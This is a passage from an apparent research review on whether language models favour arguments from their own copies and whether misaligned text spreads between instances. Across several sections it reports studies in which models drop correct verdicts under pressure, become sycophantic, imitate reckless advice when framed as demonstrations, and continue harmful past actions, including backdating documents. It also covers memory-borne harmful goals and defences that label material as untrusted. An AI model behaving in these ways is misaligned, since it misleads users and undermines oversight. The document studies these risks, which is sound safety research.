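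Here μ is the overall average, rᵢ is how much more easily arguments sway reader i than other readers, and aⱼ is how much more persuasive author j is than other authors. The last term, the same-model effect mᵢ, counts only when reader and author are the same model. For two models A and B, the interaction is

I = s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)

Each model's susceptibility and skill enter this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the effect for A plus the effect for B, so half of I is the average advantage of a model's own text. Żatuchin's premium for model judges applies the same idea to choices instead of changes of belief.

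The numbers in this example are invented. They show shifts in points on a 100-point belief scale.

| | Argument by A | Argument by B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 10 | 12 |
| Reader B | 16 | 22 |

The interaction is 10 + 22 − 12 − 16 = 4, an average advantage of 2 points for a model's own text. Reader A's results alone don't show this advantage, because B is the better author and its arguments moved A more than A's own did. B's arguments moved reader B 6 points more than A's arguments did, but moved reader A only 2 points more. If skill were the only difference between the authors, the two gaps would be equal, so the 4-point difference between them is the interaction.

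An experiment with only two models can't show how the 4 points divide between them. Each may gain 2 points from its own text, or one may gain all 4. With three or more models, the cells in which reader and author differ are enough to estimate each model's skill as an author and susceptibility as a reader, so each model's gain from its own text can be estimated separately.

The calculation also assumes that skill and susceptibility add up. Suppose instead that arguments move reader B twice as far as reader A, and that B's arguments are 20% stronger for everybody. Reader A then shifts 10 points on A's arguments and 12 on B's, while reader B shifts 20 and 24. The interaction is 10 + 24 − 12 − 20 = 2, although neither model gains anything from reading its own text. If s(i, j) is the product of a reader's susceptibility r and an author's skill a, this false interaction equals

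(r_A − r_B)(a_A − a_B)

The interaction is positive if the better author is also the more persuadable reader, and negative if the better author is harder to persuade. Models differ enough for this to matter. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models varied far more in how easily others persuaded them than in how well they persuaded. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their original decision in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, while other models mostly kept theirs. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), models argued with each other about matters of opinion and false claims, and OpenAI's o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade. A grid that included o4-mini might therefore show a negative interaction even if same-model authorship had no effect.

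Taking ratios removes the problem in this example, because (10 × 24)/(12 × 20) is exactly 1. In the earlier example the ratio is (10 × 22)/(12 × 16), or about 1.15, so the advantage appears in both calculations. An effect that appeared in only one of them would be much less convincing.

### Measuring a change of mind

Asking a model which of two arguments is more convincing is no substitute for measuring its beliefs. Bozdag and colleagues asked models to pick the more persuasive argument from pairs that had persuaded people to different degrees. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 49.3%. Guessing would give 50%. So a judge may clearly prefer its own model's arguments without changing its mind after reading them.

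Reported beliefs can mislead too. In one of Bozdag and colleagues' conversations, Llama 3.3 70B tried to convince another instance of itself that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in your stomach. The reader reported complete support at the end, but in its message it endorsed the claim only as a humorous exaggeration that could help teach people about nutrition. GPT-4o classified the message as neutral. Across all the pairs, GPT-4o's classification matched the reader's own score in 95% of conversations about opinions and 87% of those about false claims.

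To check whether the changes extended beyond the scores, the team also gave readers a multiple-choice question with the true answer and the false one the persuader had defended. Depending on the model, readers both reported support for the false answer and chose it in 64% to 78% of cases.

Detecting a small advantage also takes many conversations. Suppose each one either changes the reader's mind or doesn't, with a success rate near 50%. With n independent conversations in each of the four cells, the standard error of the average advantage is about 50/√n percentage points. An effect must be roughly 2.8 standard errors in size to be detected 80% of the time, so finding a 5-point advantage would take about 780 conversations per cell, or more than 3,000 in total. With 100 per cell, the experiment would reliably detect only an advantage of about 14 points or more. Using the same claims in every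 cell should somewhat reduce the number of conversations needed.

### Explanations other than authorship

The interaction between author and reader removes only differences in how persuasive each author is to readers overall and how easily each reader is persuaded overall, so any effect specific to an author-reader pair remains.

An author can be more persuasive to some readers than to others for reasons unrelated to shared weights. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared six persuaders on three simulated people, two played by language models and one driven by a probabilistic model of beliefs. A persuader that used only trivial arguments ranked first against one language model, second against the other, and last against the probabilistic model. An experiment with only two models, each serving as author and reader, could show a similar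 mismatch that happened to favour the own-model pairs. A study can guard against this by using many models and comparing the own-model pairs with every other way of matching authors to readers, as Żatuchin did.

Copies also start with similar opinions, which affects how well the author argues and how much the reader can be persuaded. Most persuaders in Bozdag and colleagues' study did better when they agreed with the claim they had to defend. If an experimenter tells the author to argue against whatever the reader believes, a copy usually has to argue against its own opinion, while a different model sometimes gets to defend its own. This makes the same-model effect look smaller than it is. If the author always defends the same claim, a copy that sincerely supports it will face a reader that already agrees and can't be persuaded much further.

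An experimenter can first ask every model for its opinion, then compare only claims on which A and B start from the same position. Bozdag and colleagues also normalise each change by the reader's starting score to compare readers who began at different points. Both approaches need stable starting scores. When the team asked the same questions five more times, Llama 3.1 8B's most common answer matched its original score only 16% of the time, compared with 57% to 75% for the other four models.

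Models can share mistakes as well as opinions. *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that even models from different developers often make the same errors. Two copies of one model presumably share more errors than any other pair. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain command deletes only temporary files, and so recommends it. A copy sees nothing wrong with the argument, while a different model spots the mistake. The copy would have accepted the same argument from anyone. The argument would therefore persuade the copy more than the other model, even though the copy places no special trust in its own model's writing.

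Whether to count persuasion that comes from a shared mistake as a same-model effect depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how far a bad plan could spread among copies should count it, but a researcher who wants to know whether models find their own wording convincing should not. To separate the effect of wording from that of shared mistakes, the researcher can ask the reader about each factual premise before showing it the argument, then separately analyse the arguments that rest on a false premise the reader already accepted. A different model that makes the same mistake provides a further comparison.

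A third model, C, can help separate the wording of an argument from its content. C rewrites every argument by A and B in its own style, keeping each claim and step, and the researcher recomputes the interaction. If the interaction was 4 points with the original texts and falls to 1 with the rewritten ones, wording probably accounted for most of it. If it stays at 4, the cause is more likely to be the choice of claims or a shared mistake. The readers should not include C or its siblings, since C's style may be familiar to them. The researcher also needs to check that the rewritten arguments are about as persuasive on average as the originals, because a clumsy paraphrase that weakens every argument would also shrink the interaction.

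The effect of labels needs a separate test, because models sometimes respond to the stated author regardless of the text. In a swapped-label design, each reader sees each argument under a true label, a false label and no label. Researchers can then measure the effect of the label by comparing the same text under different labels, and the effect of authorship by comparing texts by different authors under the same label. If every label is true, the two effects cannot be separated, because arguments by a copy of the reader are always labeled as such.

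Longer arguments may be more persuasive. If all readers respond equally to length, the interaction between author and reader cancels its effect, but a model that writes long arguments may also be more easily persuaded by length than other models are. The simplest control is to give every author the same word limit and check that they keep to it.

### Grids with missing rows or columns

Nobody appears to have designed a study to measure whether models find an argument more persuasive when a copy of the same model wrote it. Several teams have collected data on some of the necessary pairings of author and reader models for other purposes.

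Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested senders from several developers, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral series, on a single small receiver, Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were much more persuasive. With only one receiver, the design cannot separate a sender's general skill from a special fit with that receiver, so it cannot identify a same-model effect. They also trained senders by rewarding them for changing the receiver's opinion, and the gains carried over to other receivers. This suggests that the senders mostly learned general skill rather than tactics that work on only one receiver.

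*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) had models try to persuade copies of themselves in 60 scenarios, to check that the targets were not simply easy to persuade. GPT-5.6 Luna persuaded its own copy 38.3% of the time, while a model trained specifically to persuade succeeded against the same target 75.0% of the time. Any advantage Luna had with its copy was therefore too small to make up for the other model's training. But the comparison doesn't show whether Luna did better against its copy than a different model of equal skill would have.

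The same experiment shows that readers can respond very differently to the same persuader. Its scenarios gave targets different kinds of resistance. When the target resisted through "ambivalent avoidance", the trained persuader won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B only 12.5% of the time and from GPT-5.6 Luna 62.5% of the time. An author whose usual arguments work well against the kind of resistance a reader finds hardest to maintain would be unusually persuasive to that reader, whether or not they share weights.

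### Complete grids without a test of the diagonal

Bozdag and colleagues tested all 25 pairings of five models (two sizes of Llama, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku) in nine-turn conversations. They present the average for each pairing in heatmaps, but concentrate on how effective each persuader was across readers and how susceptible each reader was across persuaders. The ranking of persuaders was similar for opinions and false claims, with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o at the top, but susceptibility depended strongly on the subject. The GPT models resisted false claims more than 50% better than the next most resistant reader. Bozdag and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet explain these differences. The data include the five pairings of a model with itself, so a calculation like the one for A and B would show whether those pairings stand out.

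In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, Roy (2025) had nine open models play both convincers and skeptics. Roy deliberately varied how similar the two sides' personas were (0%, 50% or 90%), so the thesis mainly tests the effect of similar personas rather than shared weights. A heatmap also breaks the results down by pair of models.

Roy measured persuasion with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the skeptic's belief distributions before and after the argument. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, but it doesn't show which way the beliefs moved. A skeptic that becomes more certain of its original view also scores above zero, so a high value for an own-model pair could mean that the copy moved either toward the argument's position or away from it.

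The nine models would suit a study of whether models are more persuaded by related models, because four are different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and another is a DeepSeek model built on the Llama model in the set. If models favoured arguments from related models, those arguments should persuade them more than arguments from unrelated models, but less than arguments from their own copies.

### Arguments in court cases

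*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), a study of legal decisions, comes closer to a controlled test. It used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of various models then acted as judges, reading one argument for each party, with the two arguments always written by different models.

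All the judges received exactly the same prompts, and each author could end up on either side of a case. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as judges, so the experiment has all the cells needed for an interaction among three models. But the published measure discards the information that the calculation needs:

pairwise persuadability = |wins by author 1 − wins by author 2| / (2 × trials)

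The result is 0 if each author wins half the time and 0.25 if one of them wins 75%. Because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show which author won more often. If a Claude judge sides with Claude over Gemini in 60% of cases, and a Gemini judge sides with Gemini over Claude in 60%, both judges score 0.10. They would also both score 0.10 if both sided with Claude 60% of the time. The interaction is 20 points in the first situation and zero in the second.

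A partial calculation is still possible because Suttle and Lillis publish each judge's highest score over all pairs of authors. In most cases, that score comes from pairing GPT-5.1, the strongest author, with GPT-4o, the weakest. Assuming this holds for the judges below, adding 0.5 to the score gives the rate at which a judge sided with GPT-5.1. The table averages the two reasoning settings tested for each model.

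| Judge | Sided with GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o | Same, when authors had also seen the real lawyers' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 70% |

GPT-5.1 sided with its own model's arguments 1.5 percentage points more often than the other two judges did on average when the models writing the arguments had only the facts, and 3.7 points less often when those models had also seen the real arguments. With about 100 trials for each setting and pair of writing models, each rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so these differences are well within the margin of error. The calculation is also incomplete because GPT-4o never acted as a judge, and it might understate a preference for familiar text because both writing models come from OpenAI. The results suggest only that GPT-5.1 had no very large preference for its own model's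 arguments in this setting.

Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion. Each judge decided a case without any arguments, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The argument came either in a new prompt or after the judge's own verdict in the same conversation. The table shows how often judges changed their decision, as a range over the two settings or versions of each model.

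| Judge | New prompt | After its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |

In a new prompt, GPT-5.1 was persuaded by its own arguments slightly more often than Claude and Gemini were. But GPT-5.1 wrote all the arguments in the test, so it may just be easier to persuade than those two models. DeepSeek was persuaded far more often, even though it is a different model from the author. GPT-5.1 also had to argue against its own verdict whenever it was the model it was trying to persuade.

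Claude's susceptibility jumped when its own verdict was in the conversation, which shows that susceptibility depends on the format as well as on the model. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. An experimenter who showed a copy's argument in one format and a different model's argument in another could easily mistake the effect of the format for a same-model effect.

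In the same study, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, so a proper test should present every pair of arguments in both orders. The researchers also had an author compete with itself, with one version informed by the real lawyers' arguments and the other not. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, so better legal points made some difference independently of the author's style. Controlling the points could also complement a paraphrase test. If A and B work from an identical list of points, any remaining interaction is more likely to come from how they write.

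### Persuaders facing their own model

The closest thing to a direct test is *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta. Nine models judged items in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a prompt was harmful or whether an AI had written a text. Then GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4.1 Reasoning tried to change each judge's first verdict over ten turns, adapting its challenges to the judge's replies. Each persuader faced all nine judges, including a copy of itself. Averaged over the judges, the persuaders overturned 62% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. Across all the kinds of pressure studied, when judges changed their verdicts, they usually moved away from the correct answer.

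The researchers measured self-persuasion as how much more often a persuader succeeded against its own model than against the other judges. For Claude Opus, the difference was between 15 and 57 percentage points in most conditions. For GPT-5.4, it was smaller and sometimes negative.

This figure holds the author constant but not the reader. In the invented example, it is 10 − 16 = −6 for author A and 22 − 12 = 10 for author B. From the first figure alone, you might conclude that copies of A resist A's arguments, and from the second that copies of B are very receptive to B's, although each model may gain the same 2 points from its own text. The interaction is the sum of the two figures, 4.

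Claude Opus was the fourth most persuadable of the nine judges under sustained pressure, changing its verdict 44% of the time. This might explain part of its advantage against itself, since the most and least steadfast judges on a given task differed by 23 to 76 percentage points in how often they kept their verdict. Still, ranking fourth is not extreme, and general susceptibility would explain a 15-point gap more easily than a 57-point one.

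The design may also have hidden part of a same-model effect. The persuader always had to argue for the opposite of the judge's first verdict, and when the judge was a copy of the persuader, the persuader would probably have given that verdict itself. If persuaders are less effective when they argue for a position they disagree with, as Bozdag and colleagues found, Claude Opus was at a disadvantage with its copy that it often did not have with other judges.

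An advantage that remained after these corrections could mean that Claude trusts text that sounds like its own, but it could also mean that Claude is good at predicting what will persuade a copy of itself. A persuader that adapts to the conversation can look for the objection that would change its own mind, and that objection should work well on a copy. Rewording the arguments would do little to remove this second kind of advantage, so a paraphrase test on the Opus conversations might show which explanation is right.

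All three persuaders in the existing experiment were also judges, so it already provides most of what is needed for a better estimate. For each persuader, the researchers could take its success at persuading its own model, subtract its average success at persuading the other two, and then average the three differences. Each of the three models would appear equally often as author and reader, so differences in skill and susceptibility would cancel if their effects are additive. Including the six judges that were never persuaders would let differences in susceptibility bias the estimate again.

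Three persuaders are still very few. Three authors can be matched with three readers in only six ways, so the true matching would show the largest advantage by chance one time in six. A five-by-five grid like Bozdag and colleagues' has 120 possible matchings, enough for a convincing result if the effect is large.

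## Whether reading misaligned text makes a model misaligned

The persuasion experiments tested whether an argument changed a model's opinion. Text can also influence a model by example. If reading a few harmful answers made a model harmful in general, a misaligned instance could affect any copy that read its output.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows from narrow harmful examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

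Afonin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, reported that harmful examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context. The effect grew when they told models to prioritize the context.

Prompts in such studies usually show a series of questions with harmful answers, then a new question with a blank for the answer. The model reads harmful text, but the layout can also lead it to continue the pattern. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate the effect of the harmful text from that of the layout.

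### The same answers as examples and as documents

Liu and colleagues took reckless advice about money and extreme sports from published datasets that other researchers had made to produce misaligned models. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of this advice at a time, either as demonstrations or as documents. In the demonstration format, each piece followed the user question it answered, and the prompt ended with a new question for the model. In the document format, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions it answered.

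Gemini then answered 64 questions, many unrelated to the advice, such as what it would wish for. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-intentioned it was) and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent responses still counted toward the total number of responses, which lowered the misalignment rate.

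With ten separate sets of eight answers per topic, each condition had 640 responses. After demonstrations of financial advice, 30.6% of responses were misaligned, compared with 0.6% after documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The overall gaps were 30.0 and 31.6 points, and the gaps for the 20 individual sets ranged from 11 to 44 points.

In one example, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off friends and family back home to force complete immersion. After the documents, it called the feeling normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

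Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical danger, so a model that had become reckless only about those subjects would have scored badly on them. Liu and colleagues removed every question close to these topics, along with medical and legal ones. On the remaining 35, the rate of misaligned responses was still 28.6% for finance demonstrations and 31.4% for sports demonstrations, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents.

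The team also tried four page layouts on 35 new questions, chosen from sets designed to bring out bad traits. Demonstrations led to misaligned responses 53% to 68% of the time. Documents led to no misaligned responses in seven of the eight combinations of layout and topic. In the eighth, which presented sports advice as a plain transcript, 11.4% of responses were misaligned.

Two people who did not know which condition each response came from checked 320 of the original responses. They agreed with each other on 98% of them and found about the same gap as Claude had. They judged 31.3% of the finance responses and 26.3% of the sports responses misaligned after demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents.

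More examples did not make the effect stronger. In a smaller test with a single set of financial examples, Gemini's rate was 41% after two examples, 40% after eight and 8% after 64, as it refused more often. The longer prompts also contained different examples, so the number of examples may not be the only cause of the decline.

### What turns reading into imitation

Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, including their question-and-answer layout. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the same eight financial answers in different ways and collected 128 responses for each.

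| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with the next answer left open | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
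| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The layout alone had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples or as cases involving other people. An explicit instruction to continue worked even with documents, which had been harmless without it.

When the team replaced the harmful advice with safe advice of the same length, Gemini gave no misaligned responses, with or without the instruction. With harmful advice, the instruction raised the rate of misaligned responses from 0% to 54.3% for finance and from 1.4% to 54.3% for sports. Continuation framing (presenting text as behaviour to continue) therefore had an effect only when the text was harmful, and harmful text usually had little effect without it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that format matters in fine-tuning too.

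Part of this result is unsurprising, because a model that obeys an instruction to imitate bad advice will give bad advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts the same pattern. In the finance test, a written description of a misaligned character produced a rate of 68.8% without any examples. The demonstrations are more interesting because they contained no instruction, yet Gemini still answered unrelated questions recklessly.

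### Whose turn the harmful text is in

The experiments described so far put everything in one user message. To test the effect of the role marker, Liu and colleagues built conversations in which the harmful answers were either in the model's own earlier turns or in the results of tool calls. In some conversations, the last user message also asked the model to continue in the same way. They used the 35 new questions and three sets of answers per topic, for 105 responses per cell. The table shows the percentage of responses that were misaligned.

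| Model | Topic | Own turns | Own turns, told to continue | Tool results | Tool results, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Without the instruction, the rates were between 0% and 4.8%, even when the conversation presented the harmful answers as the model's own. The demonstrations had produced rates above 50% on the same 35 questions. Attributing harmful text to the model therefore had much less effect than laying the text out as a pattern for it to complete.

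To measure how much the role changes the effect of the instruction, Liu and colleagues calculated

Γ = (own turns, told to continue − own turns) − (tool results, told to continue − tool results)

For Gemini, Γ was 2.9 points for finance and 0 for sports, so the instruction worked about equally well in both roles. For Grok, it was 34.3 and 17.1 points, because Grok followed the instruction when the text was in its own turns but almost never when it came from a tool. The intervals for Grok's figures exclude zero, but neither figure was significant after correction in a stricter test that treated each of the seven question groups as one observation (p = 0.094 and 0.063).

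Claude's scores probably understate the effect of the instruction. One person checked 80 responses, chosen to include hard cases, from these and later experiments. The person confirmed all 14 that Claude had marked as misaligned and found 20 more, all from conditions that told the model to continue or attacked it in a similar way. The person judged all 11 Gemini responses from those conditions misaligned, while Claude marked only two. Neither found any misaligned responses in the sample from conditions without an instruction.

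### Models that did not respond

Demonstrations had a weaker effect on Grok than on Gemini. Grok gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time for finance and 12.5% for a set of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% on false beliefs and almost zero on finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses.

Those three results come from a quick screen with only 32 responses per condition. Even if the responses were independent, zero misaligned responses out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. A model as weakly affected as Kimi would produce none in about one in eight such screens. The results make an effect as large as Gemini's very unlikely in these models, but they don't rule out a small one.

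Liu and colleagues also tested openly available Qwen and Mistral models, sometimes with up to 128 examples, and found no consistent advantage for demonstrations. Most of these models refused or became incoherent. The clear positive results therefore come from two commercial models, which their providers can change without notice. Liu and colleagues don't know the mechanism. In an open model from OpenAI, they found internal activity associated with continuing harmful text, but changing it did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

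### Continuing a harmful course of action

A model could keep behaving well on unrelated questions and still continue a harmful task already under way. This is closer to the case of the two coding agents, where the second agent might help switch off the check.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested this with 100 short scenarios and 17 models. Each scenario described three harmful things the agent had already done, such as buying a leaked exam paper and using it to plan its revision. The model then chose one of four next steps, of which two were safe, one continued the harmful course and one made it worse. The description was in the user turn, so the evidence concerns text that was only labelled as the model's own.

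With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step. When the system prompt included an instruction to stay consistent with their past actions, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. They often went further than those past actions had. In one scenario, a student had been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and nine models chose to backdate a document to make the discarding look planned.

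The request had little effect when the past actions were all safe, with no model choosing a harmful step more than 8% of the time. Smaller models were less affected, perhaps because they are worse at following a pattern in the context. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 14% and GPT-5.4 nano 7%.

Some models chose harmful steps even without the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios under the neutral prompt, but this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 48%, or 42% after rearrangement. For these models, reading a description of harmful past actions was often enough to lead to another harmful choice, at least when the next step concerned the same misconduct.

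GPT-5.5 gave no misaligned responses in one study, where it saw demonstrations and then answered unrelated questions without an instruction. It made harmful choices 96% of the time in the other, where the questions stayed on the same subject and it was asked to be consistent. The results don't conflict, because the tests differed in both the questions and the instruction. Liu and colleagues do not report giving GPT-5.5 the instruction to continue.

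Rodríguez Salgado wrote the past actions himself, turned off the models' reasoning and ran each scenario once per condition. Some figures also vary without explanation. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 chose a harmful step 91% of the time in the main experiment but about 70% in a second experiment that seems to repeat the same condition.

### What this means for reading another instance's output

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the misaligned rate was mostly about 1% or less when the text appeared in documents or tool results without an instruction to continue. These conditions are the closest to a message from another instance, so an agent that reads another agent's harmful plan is unlikely to become harmful in general just from reading it. The plan may still persuade it, and longer contact may have more effect than a few excerpts. Agents in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering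 with Implicit Traits* (2026) acquired antisocial traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents.

The risk is greater when a system hands one instance's work to another to finish. Suppose the first coding agent has already disabled two checks, and the orchestrating program gives that agent's log to the second agent and asks it to carry on in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini followed instructions to continue harmful content whether the content was in its own turns or came from a tool. Grok did so mainly when the content was in its own turns, so passing it the log as a tool result would be safer than starting it from the first agent's transcript. Merging all messages into one transcript would remove that distinction.

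The same applies to material that an agent looks up. Liu and colleagues had Gemini answer questions using eight retrieved documents, some of them harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers about finance and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. When it presented the same documents as behaviour to follow, these rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. Misalignment on unrelated questions was much rarer, at 4.5% of coherent responses for finance, and was not statistically significant.

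Developers can reduce the risk by telling the model how to treat such text. Liu and colleagues put instructions to continue harmful advice in a user message, and between 40% and 56% of Gemini's responses were misaligned. When they added a system message that described the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 responses in any of the four conditions was misaligned. They tested only fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

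### The author of the harmful text

None of these experiments tested whether a model is more affected by harmful text from a copy of itself. Liu and colleagues took the harmful answers from existing datasets, and Rodríguez Salgado wrote the past actions by hand. The role markers and descriptions changed who appeared to be responsible, but the model reading the text had never written it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing this. They inserted text into models' own turns and measured whether the models noticed and whether they returned to their usual position. In one test, where the inserted turns contained seriously misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 later denied writing them in 88% of cases. But the study had no misaligned transcripts written by Opus itself, because these are hard to obtain. Opus may therefore have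 noticed that the text was foreign, or it may have denied writing anything that looked misaligned.

Their tests with harmless preferences come nearer to isolating authorship. They used everyday questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, that a model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question, and inserted text that argued for the other option. When another model rewrote the inserted text, Claude models detected it much more often, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on whether they abandoned their usual preference.

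In a second comparison, the model being tested wrote the inserted text itself, either with or without five of its own earlier answers to imitate. The imitations were much harder to detect. For text at the start of a reply, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 35% to zero. The three Claude models also returned to their usual preference somewhat less often, so a model may be more willing to go along with text that sounds like its own. But the effect was small, and the text was inserted into the model's own turn rather than a message from another instance.

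Such an effect may be even weaker when the text is harmful. Opus rejected inserted reasoning 87% of the time on questions about ethics and power-seeking, compared with 49% on questions about everyday preferences. It almost never said that someone else had written the reasoning. Instead, it treated the reasoning as its own mistake or blamed the question. Its response seems to have depended more on its values than on who it thought the author was.

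A direct test would have at least two susceptible models both write and read the harmful text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 are the obvious candidates. Each would answer the same questions with harmful advice, and people would select answers of equal length and severity. Researchers would also have to remove formatting differences, since Wang and colleagues found that models used hidden formatting tags to guess who had written a transcript. Each model would then read both sets of answers as demonstrations, documents and tool results, with and without an instruction to continue. Researchers could calculate the interaction between author and reader in the same way as for persuasion, using rates of misalignment instead of shifts in belief.

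Suppose Gemini's rate is 34% after its own text and 30% after Grok's, while Grok's is 13% after its own and 11% after Gemini's (all invented). The interaction is 34 + 13 − 30 − 11 = 6, an average advantage of 3 points for a model's own text. Since Gemini is much more susceptible than Grok, researchers should also check that the advantage appears when the rates are compared as ratios. With rates near 30%, detecting an average advantage of 5 points would take at least about 660 responses per cell, roughly as many as Liu and colleagues collected per condition. This is a minimum because responses to the same question or set of examples tend to resemble each other.

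Getting the models to write misaligned text is harder because they normally refuse, but one way around this is a harmful system prompt. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with such a prompt left a harmful goal in its memory, and an ordinary later session carried it out. However, text written under an unusual prompt may be unfamiliar to an ordinary copy. In G. and Lindsey's experiments, Llama was less confident when reading text it had written under a different persona.

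To check whether familiarity matters, researchers would need the reading models' token probabilities, which they can compute for open models. But the open Qwen and Mistral models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly refused to follow the harmful examples, so researchers would first have to find a susceptible open model.

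## Why models learn readily from text in their own distribution

Harmful examples can have a more lasting effect when a model trains on them, because fine-tuning changes the weights that all its instances share. The training text usually appears in the assistant turn, as the answer the model should have given, so it resembles a prefill more than a message from another instance.

### Small errors and small updates

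Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The training loss is the average surprise, or the logarithm of the perplexity. In the earlier invented example, the model that wrote "Delete the old logs" would start training on that sentence with a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.61 for the other model.

A training step raises the score of the token that actually came next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. For the four tokens in the example, the values of 1 − p are 0.75, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.375 for the model that wrote the text, an average of 0.46. The average for the other model is 0.78. Familiar text thus tends to change the weights less.

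When a model trains on its own text, the pushes from different examples also cancel out. The model that answers a question "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4 will write about 60 "yes" and 40 "no" in 100 answers sampled at temperature 1. Each "yes" raises the score of "yes" by 0.4 units and each "no" lowers it by 0.6, so the total is 60 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.6 = 0. If the answers came from another writer and 90 of them were "yes", the total would be 90 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6 = 30.

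A model therefore learns nothing, on average, from an unselected sample of its own output. To improve it, a developer has to add new information, for example by keeping only the correct answers or by correcting the wrong ones. Familiar text carries this information while changing little else in the model. This matters because the same weights serve many tasks, and large changes for one task can damage performance on the others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

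### Early experiments with familiar training data

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed the chat model Llama-2-7b each original training answer and had it rewrite the answer in its own words. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. For mathematics problems, they kept the original answer whenever the rewritten one reached a different result. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers, with all figures in percentages.

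| Training data | Tool use | School mathematics | Programming | Safe responses under attack | Wins against an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Tool use, original answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
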